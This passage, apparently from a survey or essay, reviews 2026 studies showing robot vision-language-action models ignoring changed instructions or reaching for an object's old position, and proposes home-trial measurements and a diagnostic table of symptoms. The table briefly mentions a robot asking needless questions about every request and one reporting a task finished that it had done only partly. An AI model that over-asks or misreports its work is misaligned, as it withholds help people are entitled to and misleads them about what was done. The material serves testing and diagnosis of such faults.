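In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot models follow a changed instruction by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object in it. In six real scenes, π0.5 went for the object from the original task 80.8% of the time and the requested one 10.8% of the time. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. In simulation, the researchers could recover the requested object from the models' internal signals, so the models had encoded the new request but mostly didn't act on it.

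Ordinary success rates don't detect this problem. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. Success for π0.5 fell from 96.9% to 51.7%. It still succeeded about half the time because most scenes came with one task in training. In the group where every task shares a scene, its success rate was 10.2%. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained and tested without instructions. Its success rate across 24 simulated tasks was 44.6%, compared with 47.8% for the version trained with instructions.

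A VLA can also follow the words of an instruction without using the object's current position. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the requested object, and five of six VLAs almost always reached for its old position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts, although its attention followed the object to the new position.

They traced the problem to two routes by which words affect π0.5's movements. One goes through the image and helps locate the named object. The other links words directly to movement and favours the place where the object stood in training. On a stricter count, the model reached the moved object 29 times out of 200. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in familiar places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, which explains why standard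 tests miss the fault. Strengthening the image route while suppressing the direct one raised success on moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Such a robot can look too literal or too ready to guess, though it is neither. If a VLA habitually carries mugs to the sink, it may do so even when the resident asks it to wipe the table, and she would think it had guessed what she wanted. If it habitually wipes the table, it may do that when she asks it to clean up, and she would think it had taken "clean" too literally. These studies used scenes with few demonstrated tasks, so a VLA with more varied training may follow instructions better.

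### Interpretation in real homes

No published trial in real homes appears to score how well a robot interprets instructions separately from how well it carries them out. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots that plan for themselves, cites Figure's trials in 30 homes, where the tasks left little to interpret. It also reports MIT Technology Review's assessment that 1X's NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks.

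A company could collect the missing measurement at little extra cost. Before instructing the robot, the resident would write down what they want, including what the robot should leave alone. An observer would record the robot's first choice of object and destination before it grasped anything, and a second person would compare that choice with the note. Whenever a remote operator took over, they would mark whether they were correcting a decision or a movement.

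### From symptoms to tests

The table lists what a tester might see, what it suggests, and a comparison that would confirm it.

| What the robot did | What it suggests | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Wiped around the plates and reported that it had finished | Excessive literalism | Repeat the request when the resident wants only the surface wiped. A literal robot behaves the same way |
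| Brought a jacket to someone who drives to work | Overconfident guessing | Make the same remark with a history of cycling and with none |
| Threw away papers that turned out to be junk mail | Possibly overconfident guessing that happened to succeed | Hide a needed form in a stack that looks the same |
| Asked about every request | Excessive caution | Pair each ambiguous request with a clear one and count the needless questions |
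| Fetched the usual mug when asked for the bowl beside it | Ignoring the words | Keep the scene and name each object in turn |
| Reached for the place where the mug used to stand | A learned link between the word and a place | Move the mug and repeat the same words |
| Went to the right mug and dropped it | A motor failure | Score reaching and lifting separately |
| Wrote a sensible reply that nobody heard | A software fault | Check the log for commands it never issued |
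| Served elders first in a home where children go first | Custom overriding a house rule | Reverse the stated rule |
| Behaved well in the test home and switched off a stove in the next | Dependence on one layout | Repeat the task in several homes |

The tester should start with two trials that name different objects. If the robot fetches the same mug both times, its behaviour in the other tests isn't evidence of how it interprets people.
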